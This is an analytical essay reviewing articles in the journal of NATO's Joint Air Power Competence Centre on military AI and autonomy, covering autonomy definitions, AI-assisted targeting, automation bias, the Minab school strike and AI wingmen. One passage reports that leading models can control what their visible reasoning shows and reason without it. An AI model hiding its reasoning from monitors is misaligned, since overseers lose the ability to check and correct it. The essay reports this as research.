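# Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Journal of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre

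## The journal, its authors and what they mean by autonomy

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) is a multinational military think tank in Kalkar, western Germany. It was founded on 1 January 2005 and, according to the JAPCC's *20-Year Anniversary Reflection* (2025), was the first centre of excellence to be accredited by NATO. Centres of excellence advise the alliance from outside its command structure, and member states fund and staff them. Twice a year the JAPCC publishes a journal, *Transforming Joint Air and Space Power*, in which officers, scientists and people from industry argue about how allied air forces should change. Since 2015 some of them have written about artificial intelligence (AI) and about aircraft that fly and fight with less human direction. They argue about what such machines can do, how far commanders should trust them, and who is responsible for the result.

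Fourteen NATO members sponsor the centre and lend it specialists from all their services. Its staff can give advice without first getting every sponsor to agree, according to the JAPCC's *About Us* page. But the centre's director, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, also commands one of its main customers, NATO's Allied Air Command at Ramstein.

The journal is closer to a professional magazine than to an academic periodical. It publishes at least 26 articles a year by staff officers and outsiders, and the centre's fact sheet, JAPCC (2025), gives their usual length as 2,000 to 2,500 words. That leaves room for a proposal and a few supporting cases, but seldom for a full experiment. Anyone may submit a manuscript. A colonel edited the JAPCC's *Journal Edition 40* (2025) with two majors as assistants, and five colonels and one civilian made up the review team. According to the issue's disclaimer,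 the views are the authors' own and do not have NATO's official approval. An article in the journal is therefore evidence of what a particular officer or engineer thought, not of alliance policy.

The defence industry both advertises in the journal and writes for it. Edition 40 opens with an advertisement by General Atomics, an American maker of military drones, for its remotely piloted aircraft and its jet-powered Gambit series. The same issue has an article, illustrated with pictures from the aerospace company Leonardo, on the Global Combat Air Programme, a fighter project of Italy, Britain and Japan. One of the article's three authors, Colonel Maurizio De Guida, leads work on requirements at the programme's government agency. In the JAPCC's *Journal Edition 39* (2025), Airbus advertised an "AI-enhanced" network for linking sensors and weapons, a few pages ahead of articles on AI in air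 command and on uncrewed aircraft that work alongside crewed ones. None of this proves that a company shaped an article, but readers should know that firms advertise products beside articles on whether to buy them, and that contributors sometimes work for the programmes they write about.

### What the centre has published on AI

In June 2026, the JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* web page listed 20 publications: nine journal articles, seven conference papers, three white papers and a flyer. The page is a poor guide to the journal by itself, because most of its entries aren't journal articles and it omits several relevant pieces listed on the JAPCC's *Air Operations* page: "Defining the Swarm", on groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves; "Manned-Unmanned Teaming", on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying one mission together; "The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous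 Collaborative Platform Strategy"; and "Train, Adapt, Repeat", on AI in the training of air controllers. Even with these added, AI is a minor subject for the journal, whose 42 editions contain roughly 550 pieces, at 26 articles a year.

The emphasis moved from vehicles to AI in general, and vehicles returned as a subject once people had a more definite idea of what they were for. The earliest journal article on the AI page, from the centre's tenth-anniversary issue (Edition 20, July 2015), is about how much vehicles (drones, missiles and satellites) can do unaided. In 2018 Andy Fawkes and Lieutenant Colonel Martin Menzel discussed AI as a general technology with many military uses. In 2024 Colonel Antonios Chochtoulas asked whether ChatGPT and similar language models had a place in military work. Edition 39 (May 2025) included Lieutenant Colonel Mark Meeuwissen's article on AI in air command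 and the article on autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), which are uncrewed aircraft that turn a human's orders into their own actions and work alongside crewed aircraft. The article on training controllers followed in Edition 40 that September. The progression is not smooth, since none of the twelve main articles in the JAPCC's *Journal Edition 41* (2026) has AI or autonomy in its title. Outside the journal, the centre published a handbook on AI in March 2026 and a roadmap for ACPs later that year.

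### Grading autonomy

The journal's authors don't all mean quite the same thing by "autonomy". The centre defines it on its AI page as the capability to accomplish a pre-defined mission without further human interaction or supervision. The degree of autonomy ranges from semi-autonomy to full autonomy and depends on six abilities: sensing, analysing, communicating, planning, decision-making and acting. In this definition, the six abilities together make up the system's artificial intelligence.

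Most of this wording comes from *Platform Autonomy* (2015), which Hans-Ludwig Besser and Dennis Göge wrote with Michael Huggins of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Dirk Zimper. The article drew on the work of a NATO panel of some 700 vehicle engineers and scientists. Besser had been technical director of Bayern-Chemie, a subsidiary of the missile maker MBDA, and still advised the company; Göge worked at the German Aerospace Center and chaired the panel. *Platform Autonomy* defines autonomy as the capability to accomplish a mission "with or without" further human interaction, while the web page says only "without". The older wording fits a sliding scale better, because a semi-autonomous machine by definition still involves some human interaction, so the lower half of the scale contradicts a definition that says only "without".

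Besser and Göge grade a machine's autonomy with a model called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the amount of operator interaction the mission requires. A drone that circles over an empty sea without needing an operator may therefore rate lower than one that needs occasional help over a defended city.

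They place two aircraft in the model as examples. The first is a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone of the kind NATO forces already flew for surveillance. It is slow, at around Mach 0.3, it flies within reach of many air defences, and its mission is complicated in every respect, so they put its autonomy on the low side. The second is a hypersonic strike vehicle, then still in technology demonstration. Its flight is physically far more demanding, but its mission is simple, like that of a cruise missile, and a smart autopilot can handle it, so they put its expected autonomy on the high side.

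That second placing is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. A few paragraphs earlier, the same authors say that a cruise missile flying by autopilot to a target that people chose beforehand exhibits "automation rather than autonomy", even when nobody intervenes in flight. If so, a faster cruise missile with a better autopilot ought to count as automation too. They seem to use two tests at once. Under one, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it works without an operator, while under the other it has to make substantial decisions, such as identifying the target. Much of the later disagreement about "autonomous" weapons arises because speakers have different tests in mind.

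Besser and Göge were cautious about what was feasible in 2015. Operational drones could follow a commanded course, and the larger ones could mostly take off and land automatically, but operators on the ground still made the decisions. Besser and Göge expected humans and machines to work as a team in the next stage, with people still setting the objective but doing less of the monitoring. Groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft might follow, with the human acting like the commander of a unit, though not in the near future. They acknowledged that more autonomy needs more sensors, computing, power and perhaps communications bandwidth, which makes an aircraft heavier and more expensive, and that somebody has to certify that it is safe. They cited the German EuroHawk, a surveillance drone, as a recent case in which the difficulty of flying safely among other air traffic proved a possible "show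 stopper" for a purchase. They thought it was still wholly unresolved how to predict the behaviour of humans and machines working together.

Besser and Göge also judged fully autonomous systems unlikely in the foreseeable future. The forecast has held up, but partly because they meant systems "completely independent from human directions", which hardly any air force wants. They also quote a much less demanding definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a fully autonomous system accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention, while adapting to conditions. By that standard, full autonomy is an engineering target that the field has been approaching. In May 2024 the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in a modified F-16 controlled solely by AI software. The JAPCC now describes ACPs as "mission-autonomous"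 aircraft that team with human crews, which is close to the next stage that Besser and Göge expected.

### Haider's objection to the word

Haider (2012), in *Machines Do Not Think!*, had already argued for dropping the word "autonomy". Haider complained that it had become a buzzword which industry, the military and the public each understood differently. The piece is a flyer, a short paper that the centre published separately from the journal, and it came out almost three years before *Platform Autonomy*. André Haider was then a German army major and the centre's expert on remotely piloted aircraft, and later wrote much of its work on the law of autonomous weapons.

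The argument begins with the ordinary meaning of "autonomous", which comes from the Greek for having one's own law. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the capacity to deliberate and decide on the basis of a moral law that one gives oneself. Engineers mean much less by the word, and Haider quotes the same NIST definition that Besser and Göge would later use. A car's navigation system meets this definition because, once the driver enters a destination, it picks the shortest or most economical route and changes it when there is a traffic jam or the driver takes a wrong turn. Yet nobody calls such a system autonomous, because most people understand the word in its philosophical sense. When they hear it applied to an armed aircraft, they think of the *Terminator* films.

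Haider concludes that however independent a system looks, it remains automated, because it is strictly bound to the rules people gave it, no matter how broad or complex they are. The engineers should therefore say "automated", with several levels up to "fully automated". Haider also has a moral reason for avoiding "autonomous", since calling a machine autonomous in Kant's sense would imply that it is responsible for what it does, and Haider wants the responsibility to stay with people.

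Besser and Göge also think the public mistakes autonomy for a licence to kill, but they keep the technical term and leave the misunderstanding to political debate. Keeping the term has a practical advantage. If being bound by rules is enough to make a system automated rather than autonomous, then a thermostat and a drone that selects its own targets are both automated, and one needs Haider's levels of automation to tell them apart. Those levels would have to make the same distinctions as the levels of autonomy they replace.

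Learning systems are a more serious difficulty for Haider. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, explain that modern AI systems derive their capabilities from data rather than explicit programming. An engineer who trains a neural network to find missile launchers in aerial photographs chooses the photographs, the labels and the training method, but writes no rule about what a launcher looks like. The training process determines the network's internal settings. If the network later mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, nobody programmed the error, and there may be no readable rule that explains it. So the claim that these systems only execute what people have programmed is no longer literally true, at least for this kind of software.

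The point about Kant still holds, though. A trained network still pursues an objective that somebody else chose, and training gives it no moral law of its own. Chochtoulas and Nayyar likewise hold that accountability lies with people, never with the system. The recommendation to say "automated" is harder to defend, because the word suggests that the designers know in advance which steps the machine will take. According to the handbook, learning systems can fail unpredictably in conditions that their training data did not cover, and a commander who hears that such a system is "automated" may expect it to behave more predictably than it can.

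### One detour, four arrangements

Two separate questions are enough to compare the authors: how a machine arrives at an action, and whether a person can approve or stop it. Automation means a machine carries out steps its designers fixed in advance. Autonomy is a machine's ability to complete an assigned mission without further human input, and it comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.

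An uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft might be halfway to a bridge it was sent to photograph when it detects the radar of a previously unknown air-defence battery close to its planned route.

If the aircraft is merely automated, its planners loaded an instruction before take-off to switch to route B on detecting a radar of this type. The aircraft switches without assessing route B. If a second battery covers that route, or if the planners didn't list this type of radar, the aircraft flies on into danger.

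Suppose instead that the aircraft's software can work out new routes. With a human in the loop, the software might offer the operator two detours, one longer and one nearer to a known gun position, and the aircraft changes course only after the operator picks one. The operator may know things that the software does not, such as that friendly helicopters are about to use the same valley. But choosing takes time, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the aircraft can't receive the decision. With a human on the loop, the aircraft turns at once and displays the new route to the operator, who can overrule it. This is faster, but its safety depends on how attentive the operator is. An operator who supervises eight aircraft, or whose screen updates a minute late, may have the authority to intervene but no real chance to do so.

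Under full autonomy as NIST defines it, no one supervises the flight. The aircraft chooses its detour, calculates whether it has enough fuel left to photograph the bridge from the other side, returns home if it does not, and reports afterwards. People still chose the bridge, and they may have forbidden the aircraft to cross a certain border.

A purely automated system can also have a human in the loop. A cautious commander could demand human approval even for the pre-loaded switch to route B. A detour is the easy case, since a car's navigation system makes one without approval and nobody objects. The aircraft could also respond to the radar by firing at it. In 2012 Haider asked whether a highly automated aircraft under attack should take only defensive measures or use lethal force, and held that even a fully automated system must have a human's authorisation before it uses live ammunition.

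## Should AI speed up command decisions, and when can its advice be trusted?

The journal's main argument for AI in command is that it would save time. Sensors collect more data than a headquarters can read, and a war against an equally strong opponent would produce more targets than its staff could process. Hart (2025) makes this case most forcefully in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. Hart, a retired air vice-marshal with more than 30 years in Royal Air Force intelligence, considers NATO's targeting system unfit for such a war. Targeting here covers everything from finding a possible target to ordering the strike.

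Hart's main evidence is the Libyan campaign of 2011. NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day against a weak state, and Hart attributes much of the difficulty to the targeting system, not only to a shortage of aircraft. A war with a peer would require hundreds a day. Hart thinks cloud computing and AI could raise capacity more than tenfold without more specialists, which on the Libyan figures would mean 200 to 300 targets a day. But Hart cites no trial that showed a gain near this size, and advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing. Tenfold output from the same staff would also leave specialists a tenth of the time for each target, so targets would get less checking unless software did most of it.

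One European general hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. That is at least a hundred times the Libyan rate, although identifying a target is less work than attacking it. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future forces, has a targeting project meant to let NATO sense, decide and act at machine speed.

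Hart's second argument, which doesn't depend on volume, is that front-line units should be able to find and attack targets when they have lost contact with headquarters. In Iraq and Afghanistan, surveillance aircraft sent their data to analysts who were often on another continent. This worked because the enemy could neither shoot down the aircraft nor cut the links, but a peer adversary could do both. Hart's example is a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops sharing data in the Baltic. The argument seems right, but it supports giving local crews better software rather than removing their approval, because a corvette cut off from headquarters still has a captain who can approve an attack.

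In *The Heart of Decision Superiority*, Bellione (2023) is more concerned about the volume of data than the number of targets. Bellione, a retired US Air Force colonel and reconnaissance specialist, says a force has "decision superiority" when it understands the situation better than its opponent and can act before the opponent reacts. More sensors don't guarantee this, because someone has to find the few relevant items in the data, a task Bellione wants AI to do. The article's historical examples give mixed support to its subtitle, which refers to wars won or lost in seconds. British radar gave fighter squadrons more time in 1940, but the raid that killed Osama bin Laden followed exhaustive intelligence work and rehearsal, and a quicker decision would have added little.

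### One decision, from sensor to order

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described air combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the opponent gains the advantage. Fawkes and Menzel (2018), in *The Future Role of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on work for NATO's research organisation to list what AI should do at each step. To see where the journal's authors differ, suppose a headquarters is hunting a mobile missile launcher that may be hiding near a village.

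A command decision starts with sensor data, such as drone video, radar tracks and radio traffic, and perhaps a villager's post on social media. Fawkes and Menzel, Bellione and Hart would all let software collect and sort these data. Fawkes and Menzel also expect the software to verify them, which is harder because the post may be a year old or planted to deceive.

Software then fuses the data into one picture, which means working out whether three reports describe three launchers or the same one. Chochtoulas (2024), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Modern Warfare*, proposes that language models help a human operator combine and assess such reports. Fawkes and Menzel ask for a condensed display that still contains the detail needed for the decision. This is difficult because leaving out a detail such as the date of a photograph makes the display easier to read but more dangerous.

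In the third step, the staff produce options, such as striking the launcher now, waiting until it leaves the village, or jamming its communications. Fawkes and Menzel want the machine to recommend courses of action and list the enemy's probable responses and the likely consequences. Chochtoulas would use language models to help the staff develop and compare options. Meeuwissen (2025), in *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2, Education, Training, Exercise*, would let a machine draft the air plan and have human planners add timings and coordinate it with other missions.

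The authors disagree about the fourth step, the choice. Meeuwissen leaves it to the commander. Fawkes and Menzel think attacks on ground targets should "probably" still require a person able to intervene. Hart wants a "command rheostat", a setting that commanders turn up or down. People would keep tight control over strategic targets, where a mistake might provoke a nuclear response, while the system could engage artillery and missile launchers faster than any human could decide. Hart's system might therefore attack the launcher near the village without human approval.

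The last step is giving the order. Fawkes and Menzel foresee that, under time pressure, a person might do no more than approve a pre-programmed action, or the system might act by itself. In Hart's design, software can match a weapon to the target, supply precise coordinates and direct the attack. Bellione's opening scene ends with a combat drone receiving a new task within seconds, but Bellione does not say who, if anyone, approved it.

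War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, describes a model that goes beyond Boyd's. The system predicts what will happen and acts automatically once its confidence passes a preset threshold. Humans still make a decision in this model, but they make it earlier and about launchers in general rather than about each one. Whoever sets the threshold can't know who will be near a particular launcher when the system acts.

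### A plan in 30 seconds

The third step has at least been tried. In late 2017 NATO started a study of AI in air planning, led by the German Air Force with French and JAPCC experts. *Exploiting AI in Command and Control of the Air Battlespace* (Pilgaard, 2020), a JAPCC conference paper, explains the design. The team watched and interviewed planners during a demanding exercise in 2019 and found that those planning composite air operations, attacks by a package of different aircraft, had the heaviest workload, so it built a software agent for that task. The agent learned by reinforcement. It tried plans against a simulated opponent and received a reward when one succeeded, while professional planners checked its learning.

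In February 2022, after practising on thousands of scenarios, the agent took part in Kalkar Sky, an exercise to certify Germany's air command headquarters. The commander received its plans alongside those of the human staff, who worked from the same data. Meeuwissen reports that the agent could produce a limited air plan within 30 seconds and calls the small test a success. But the agent attacked only known targets, and the scenario excluded night operations and weather. Meeuwissen gives no figures on how good the plans were, how much correction they needed or how often the commander preferred one to the staff's, so the trial supports a claim about the agent's speed but hardly any about the quality of its plans.

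Even the gain in speed is smaller than a comparison of 30 seconds with 72 hours suggests. An air headquarters takes 72 hours to get from planning to execution of its daily tasking order, which tells every unit what to do, where and when. As Meeuwissen points out, much of that time exists so that units can prepare and the headquarters can ration munitions and aircraft several days ahead, and AI can't speed this up. It can reduce the hours that staff spend copying data between incompatible systems or working out refuelling plans. Meeuwissen also recommends AI for exercises, where a bad machine decision harms nobody and AI could play the enemy air force and ease the shortage of instructors.

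A later experiment, the US Air Force's DASH 2, did look at quality. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, AI gave battle managers more recommendations than humans did, faster and with about the same accuracy. This is better evidence for Hart and Bellione than Kalkar Sky is, because it suggests that AI can speed up advice without making it less accurate, at least in an experiment. Neither trial tested what happens when an enemy corrupts the data.

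Pilgaard acknowledged that the agent is weak in situations unlike those it has practised, and wanted people to check its final recommendation against the rules of engagement. But Pilgaard also wrote that the agent gives its recommendation "with certainty", because it has rehearsed so many optimal outcomes. Those outcomes were optimal in the simulation, so a commander would be wrong to treat the agent's certainty as a fact about the real battle.

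### Faster than whom?

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, questions whether Boyd's cycle is a suitable model. Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, wrote the paper for the JAPCC's conference, not its journal, and it reads like a reply to the argument for speed. Boyd had in mind two fighter pilots in similar aircraft. Those who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop assume that the enemy thinks as we do and sees similar information, which may be false of a foreign government. They also neglect timing, because a force that rushes through its own cycle may act before action would help most. An alliance also has many people whose cycles run at different speeds and depend on each other, so an error in one observation can spread through all of them.

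These objections count against extending Hart's argument from launchers to whole campaigns, and Hart partly concedes this by keeping strategic targets under central control. They don't refute the narrower claim about launchers. A launcher that fires and drives off within minutes resembles Boyd's duel quite closely, and a commander who decides too late loses the chance to strike it.

Daniels warns of escalation, a danger that the advocates of speed mostly pass over. In a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame, widespread AI and autonomous systems led to faster escalation, and the machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One wargame can show that this is possible but not how likely it is. In *Wargaming the Complex Battlespace*, Jux and Morris (2026) note that wargames in general depend on a few people's decisions and mislead anyone who treats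 them as predictions. They still propose using wargames to find out, before NATO fields fast systems, which decisions it can safely delegate and where it needs a human check. Hart's rheostat would need that kind of test, because nobody yet knows how it should be set.

### When people stop checking

Fawkes and Menzel thought that trust, rather than technical ability, would limit military AI. People can trust a machine too little or too much, and excessive trust is harder to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), which Cowen and Williams wrote with Doug Cherry, the chief executive of their engineering firm, explains how this bias develops. Long periods of smooth operation, boredom and fatigue make operators less alert. People also tend to supervise in whatever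 way takes the least mental effort, and they assume that the machine analyses better than they do. Operators can therefore be less vigilant with a system that is nearly always right than with one that often fails.

Their conference paper leaves the question in its title open. By their definitions, which differ slightly from most authors', a person in the loop can start or stop the automation, while a person on the loop controls only its planning. They consider a human in the loop mandatory during testing, training and early use, and would loosen control in stages. To counter automation bias, they prefer "management by consent", in which the system acts only after the operator agrees, to "management by exception", in which the operator steps in only if something looks wrong. They also want the display to show the steps behind a recommendation and make the operator criticise the recommendation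 and plan for alternatives.

They also want automation to give warning before it fails. Their example is an uncrewed boat whose software increases engine power after seaweed fouls the propeller. The boat holds its position until the engine reaches its limit, so the software needs to report how hard it is compensating for the supervisor to act in time. Cowen and Williams propose a testbed in which experts choose between pairs of machine-generated strike plans and give their reasons, but they report no results. They also do not require management by consent when there is almost no time to decide. Since their subject is launching and stopping hypersonic weapons, this exception covers many of the cases they care about.

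In *Bots Taking Over*, Bayram (2021) predicts that people will gradually become subordinate to machines as battles grow faster and more complicated. Bayram, a Turkish air force major with a doctorate on automated trading, points to the stock market, where algorithms already make many of the decisions. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a trading firm learns within moments whether a trade lost money, while a headquarters may not learn for weeks whom it hit. Bayram knows the stakes differ, and says the vital question is the consequences of wrong decisions, not the accuracy of machine decisions in general.

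However, the two are hard to separate. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 50 is wrong (none of these papers gives a real error rate). At 25 targets a day, that means one wrong strike every two days. At 300 a day, it means six every day, with less time for anyone to catch them. A military that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate tenfold to keep the number of wrong strikes constant.

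### Explanations and bad data

To check AI advice, an operator needs to know what it is based on. Chochtoulas warns that language models are "black boxes" that people struggle to understand, that they pick up biases from their training text, and that they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Chochtoulas also points out, fairly, that human decisions are often biased and hard to explain too. Still, a commander can question a staff officer about a bad plan, and has usually worked with that officer long enough to know when to be suspicious.

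To address bias and hallucination, Chochtoulas recommends better-selected training data, continuous checks on the output and human oversight, with the models as supporting tools. The article concludes that a person should stay in the loop, but also that fast battles against a strong opponent might make systems with less human control, or none, "inevitable". Chochtoulas describes earlier how this could happen if an opponent adopts flawed AI and NATO members copy it because they fear falling behind. This describes a race well, but the result wouldn't necessarily be an advantage, because members that copied an unreliable system would also copy its errors.

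Poor data cause a different problem, because even a perfectly explained system fails if its inputs are wrong. Bellione worries that an enemy might taint training data and that the military's present testing methods may not suit systems that learn. Fawkes and Menzel expect opponents to try to deceive AI, and deliberate changes to an object's appearance can make image-recognition software misidentify it. Bellione proposes a risk-management framework that covers testing, transparency and data protection, while Fawkes and Menzel call for standards and certification. Both proposals are sensible, though neither article sets out a test that a system must pass. Daniels gives a more specific starting point, maintenance and logistics, where militaries have representative data and users are not under fire.

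Some of these judgements are now out of date. In 2018 Fawkes and Menzel described research on AI for command decisions as in its infancy, and in 2024 Chochtoulas knew of no public example of a military using language models. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI that can read a mass of reports and draft several courses of action no longer looks distant. But METR's tasks have answers that people can check, whereas a headquarters seldom finds out whether a plan it rejected would have worked better.

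The ability to see how models reach their answers hasn't improved at the same rate. Recent models can write out their reasoning, which looks like what Chochtoulas and Bellione wanted. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. A model's explanation is therefore useful as a list of things to check, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

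### The centre's later answers

In the JAPCC's 2026 handbook, Chochtoulas and Nayyar take a cautious view, treating AI as support for human judgement and warning commanders about biased data, opaque algorithms and automation bias. They recommend rigorous validation and a human in the loop, and they want commanders to understand enough to question vendors' claims. The advice on validation is sound, but a human in the loop is a doubtful safeguard against automation bias, because the bias is that person's own tendency to trust the system too much. An officer could meet the formal requirement by approving 300 recommendations a day without reading them, which would not protect anyone from the system's errors.

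NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) goes further into this problem in *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (2025), a study with partners including the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The researchers reviewed literature and doctrine, interviewed experts and examined two systems in use, the American Project Maven and Ukraine's Delta. They identify three needs: staff who understand their systems, protection against the skill loss that automation causes, and "cognitive diversity", meaning that people and machines shouldn't all come to think alike. C2COE's follow-up, *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), adds changes in military culture and more training to these needs.

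The study's concerns apply to Meeuwissen's proposal. At Kalkar Sky, the agent and the staff planned separately, so the commander had two independent plans to compare. Meeuwissen also suggests giving planners the agent's plan as a baseline. That saves more time, but everyone then starts from the plan's assumptions and may never consider an option it left out. Meeuwissen wants trained staff to be able to take over after a cyberattack, which they can do only if they plan by hand often enough to stay good at it. But independent planning takes hours, and a headquarters that adopts AI because it is short of staff will be tempted to drop the separate staff plan first.

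### Maven and the strike on Minab

In 2025 NATO bought a system of the kind Hart describes. It is a version of Maven, supplied by the American company Palantir, which combines intelligence data to help staff find and select targets. American forces used Maven in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The volume Hart wants is evidently possible, at least for a military with American resources, but it is unclear whether NATO could reach it without more specialists.

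One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

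Palantir's reply and the press accounts could both be true, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old record of what a building is for. If the intelligence was out of date, more speed would only have brought the error to the commander sooner, which is the danger Daniels described in 2021. If somebody did raise a warning, the process carried on despite it, and requiring a human to approve each strike would not have been enough. To decide between these explanations, investigators would have to establish how old the information was, whether the screen showed its age, and how long the person who approved the strike spent looking at it.

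## Autonomous aircraft: replacing crews, flying with them, or attacking in swarms

If people should hand any military task over to a machine completely, air combat is a good candidate, because a pilot in a dogfight can't wait for somebody to check a machine's recommendation, as a headquarters usually can. Articles in the JAPCC journal discuss this possibility and two others: uncrewed aircraft that take orders from a crew nearby, and cheap ones that attack in large numbers.

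### Replacing the pilot

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged the final of AlphaDogfight, a tournament between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program then beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0, according to Asia Business Daily's *Implications of AI and Pilot Aerial Combat Confrontation*. Ichaso (2022) notes in *Artificial Intelligence – Human Symbiosis in Fighter Aircraft* that the pilot lost faster than the program's machine opponents had. Ichaso, a Spanish lieutenant colonel and former EF-18 instructor, was examining Elon Musk's remark that the era of the fighter jet had passed.

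There is a good case for replacing crews. A program can learn by trial and error in several simulators at once and pass the results to other programs. It calculates faster than a person and doesn't lose consciousness in a hard turn. Ichaso suspects that the pilot might have done even worse in a missile fight beyond visual range, which requires calculating distances, heights and speeds very quickly.

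But the simulation left out much of what makes air combat hard. The pilot had to follow the opponent by eye through a virtual-reality headset, while the program received the opponent's exact flight data. In real combat, a pilot or a program has to infer those data from radar and other sensors, which are sometimes wrong. This also counts against Ichaso's guess about missile fights, because jamming and deception would corrupt the data that the program was given in the simulation. The program also needed a rack of computers and servers too large to fit in a fighter.

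Ichaso also has doubts about a pilot and an AI sharing a cockpit. Should the AI be able to take control without permission to save the aircraft? If the only winning turn would make the pilot black out, may the AI make it, and may it then fire? Who leads a formation when some of its pilots are unconscious? Ichaso concludes that the pilot should keep flying and that the AI should supply information and warnings and perhaps take over in emergencies.

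These are good reasons not to mix the two carelessly, but they don't show that a fighter needs a pilot, since an aircraft with nobody on board has no handover problem. Ichaso concedes that a human-AI team may be inferior to an opponent's unrestricted AI. The better argument for the pilot is that nobody knows how an AI would respond to a situation its training didn't include.

Ichaso expected a real dogfight between a human and an AI to test this, and such fights have since taken place. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) describes Frank Kendall's flight of May 2024, in which the AI-controlled F-16, the X-62A, flew several engagements against a piloted fighter. The software can evidently control a real jet at close quarters. But Anderson gives no score and doesn't say how the software got its opponent's position, so the flight doesn't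 answer the objection about sensors. Kendall came away convinced that the Air Force must have the technology, according to Kompas' *US Creates Breakthrough Artificial Intelligence Technology for Fighter Jets* (2024), but he was the official in charge of the service and had spent about an hour in the air.

So far the US Air Force is keeping its pilots. Its planned F-47 fighter has a pilot, and the service wants semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside it. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) presents this arrangement as likely to last for some time.

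### Directing an uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit

Helicopter crews worked with drones well before AI wingmen were proposed for fighter pilots. In *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Rossetti (2020), an Italian army helicopter pilot, asks whether working with drones is an opportunity for these crews or an overload. Rossetti uses the five levels of control in a NATO standard, STANAG 4586. At level 1, a crew receives the drone's pictures through somebody else's equipment, and at level 2 directly. Level 3 adds control of the drone's sensors, level 4 control of its flight, and level 5 control of its launch and landing.

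The American AH-64E Apache works at levels 2 to 4. Its crew can send a drone over a ridge, point the camera at a suspected target and share the picture with troops on the ground while the helicopter stays out of danger. The crew doesn't have to describe what it wants to a distant drone operator, who may speak another language, so there are fewer chances to misidentify a target. A drone could also carry weapons, act as a decoy, jam radars or drop supplies in a rescue.

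The drawback is that a crew controlling a drone must also fly its own helicopter. Rossetti draws on a 2015 study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which warned that teaming might improve pilots' awareness of the target but reduce their awareness of their own flight. A pilot who feels the helicopter bank left while the screen shows the drone turning right may become disoriented. Rossetti recommends better cockpit displays and objective measurements of workload, and mentions a system from the manufacturer Leonardo that would monitor a crew's stress by infrared. But the article doesn't report how much a drone adds to a crew's workload, or at which level of control the crew makes more mistakes, so its question remains open. Helicopter crews are likely to get more aircraft to manage even if it stays unanswered. In November 2025 The Defense Post reported a Japanese experiment in commanding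 a group of jet drones from a helicopter.

Autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) are meant to reduce the burden by taking orders instead of steering commands. In Anderson's example, a reconnaissance ACP flies into defended airspace, finds a target and notifies the pilot of a crewed fighter. The pilot sends a new task to an armed ACP nearby, such as attacking the target or suppressing an air-defence battery, and the armed ACP works out how to carry it out. Other ACPs might receive only an occasional update from a human. Anderson lists five kinds of ACP, for combat, reconnaissance, bombing, transport and training.

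Recent American tests show that pilots can give such orders. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* reports that in 2025 the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in a combat training scenario. BriefGlance's *Air Force's Drone Wingman Takes Flight with Autonodyne Software* (2026), which draws on the software supplier's news, reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone through tactical manoeuvres in February 2026. A tablet is convenient for a demonstration, but looking down at it can distract a pilot from watching for missiles.

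It is much less clear whether pilots trust these aircraft. AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights are both part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which uses dogfights to increase trust in combat autonomy, according to an agency spokesman cited by SDQuébec. There seem to be no public figures on whether it succeeded. More trust isn't always better, because of automation bias. A useful trial would record how often pilots took back control and how often they were right to. Air & Space Forces Magazine has criticised developers for concentrating on removing the human from the machine, and has called for combat pilots to help decide how the drones should interact with crews.

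### Anderson's missing pieces and the centre's roadmap

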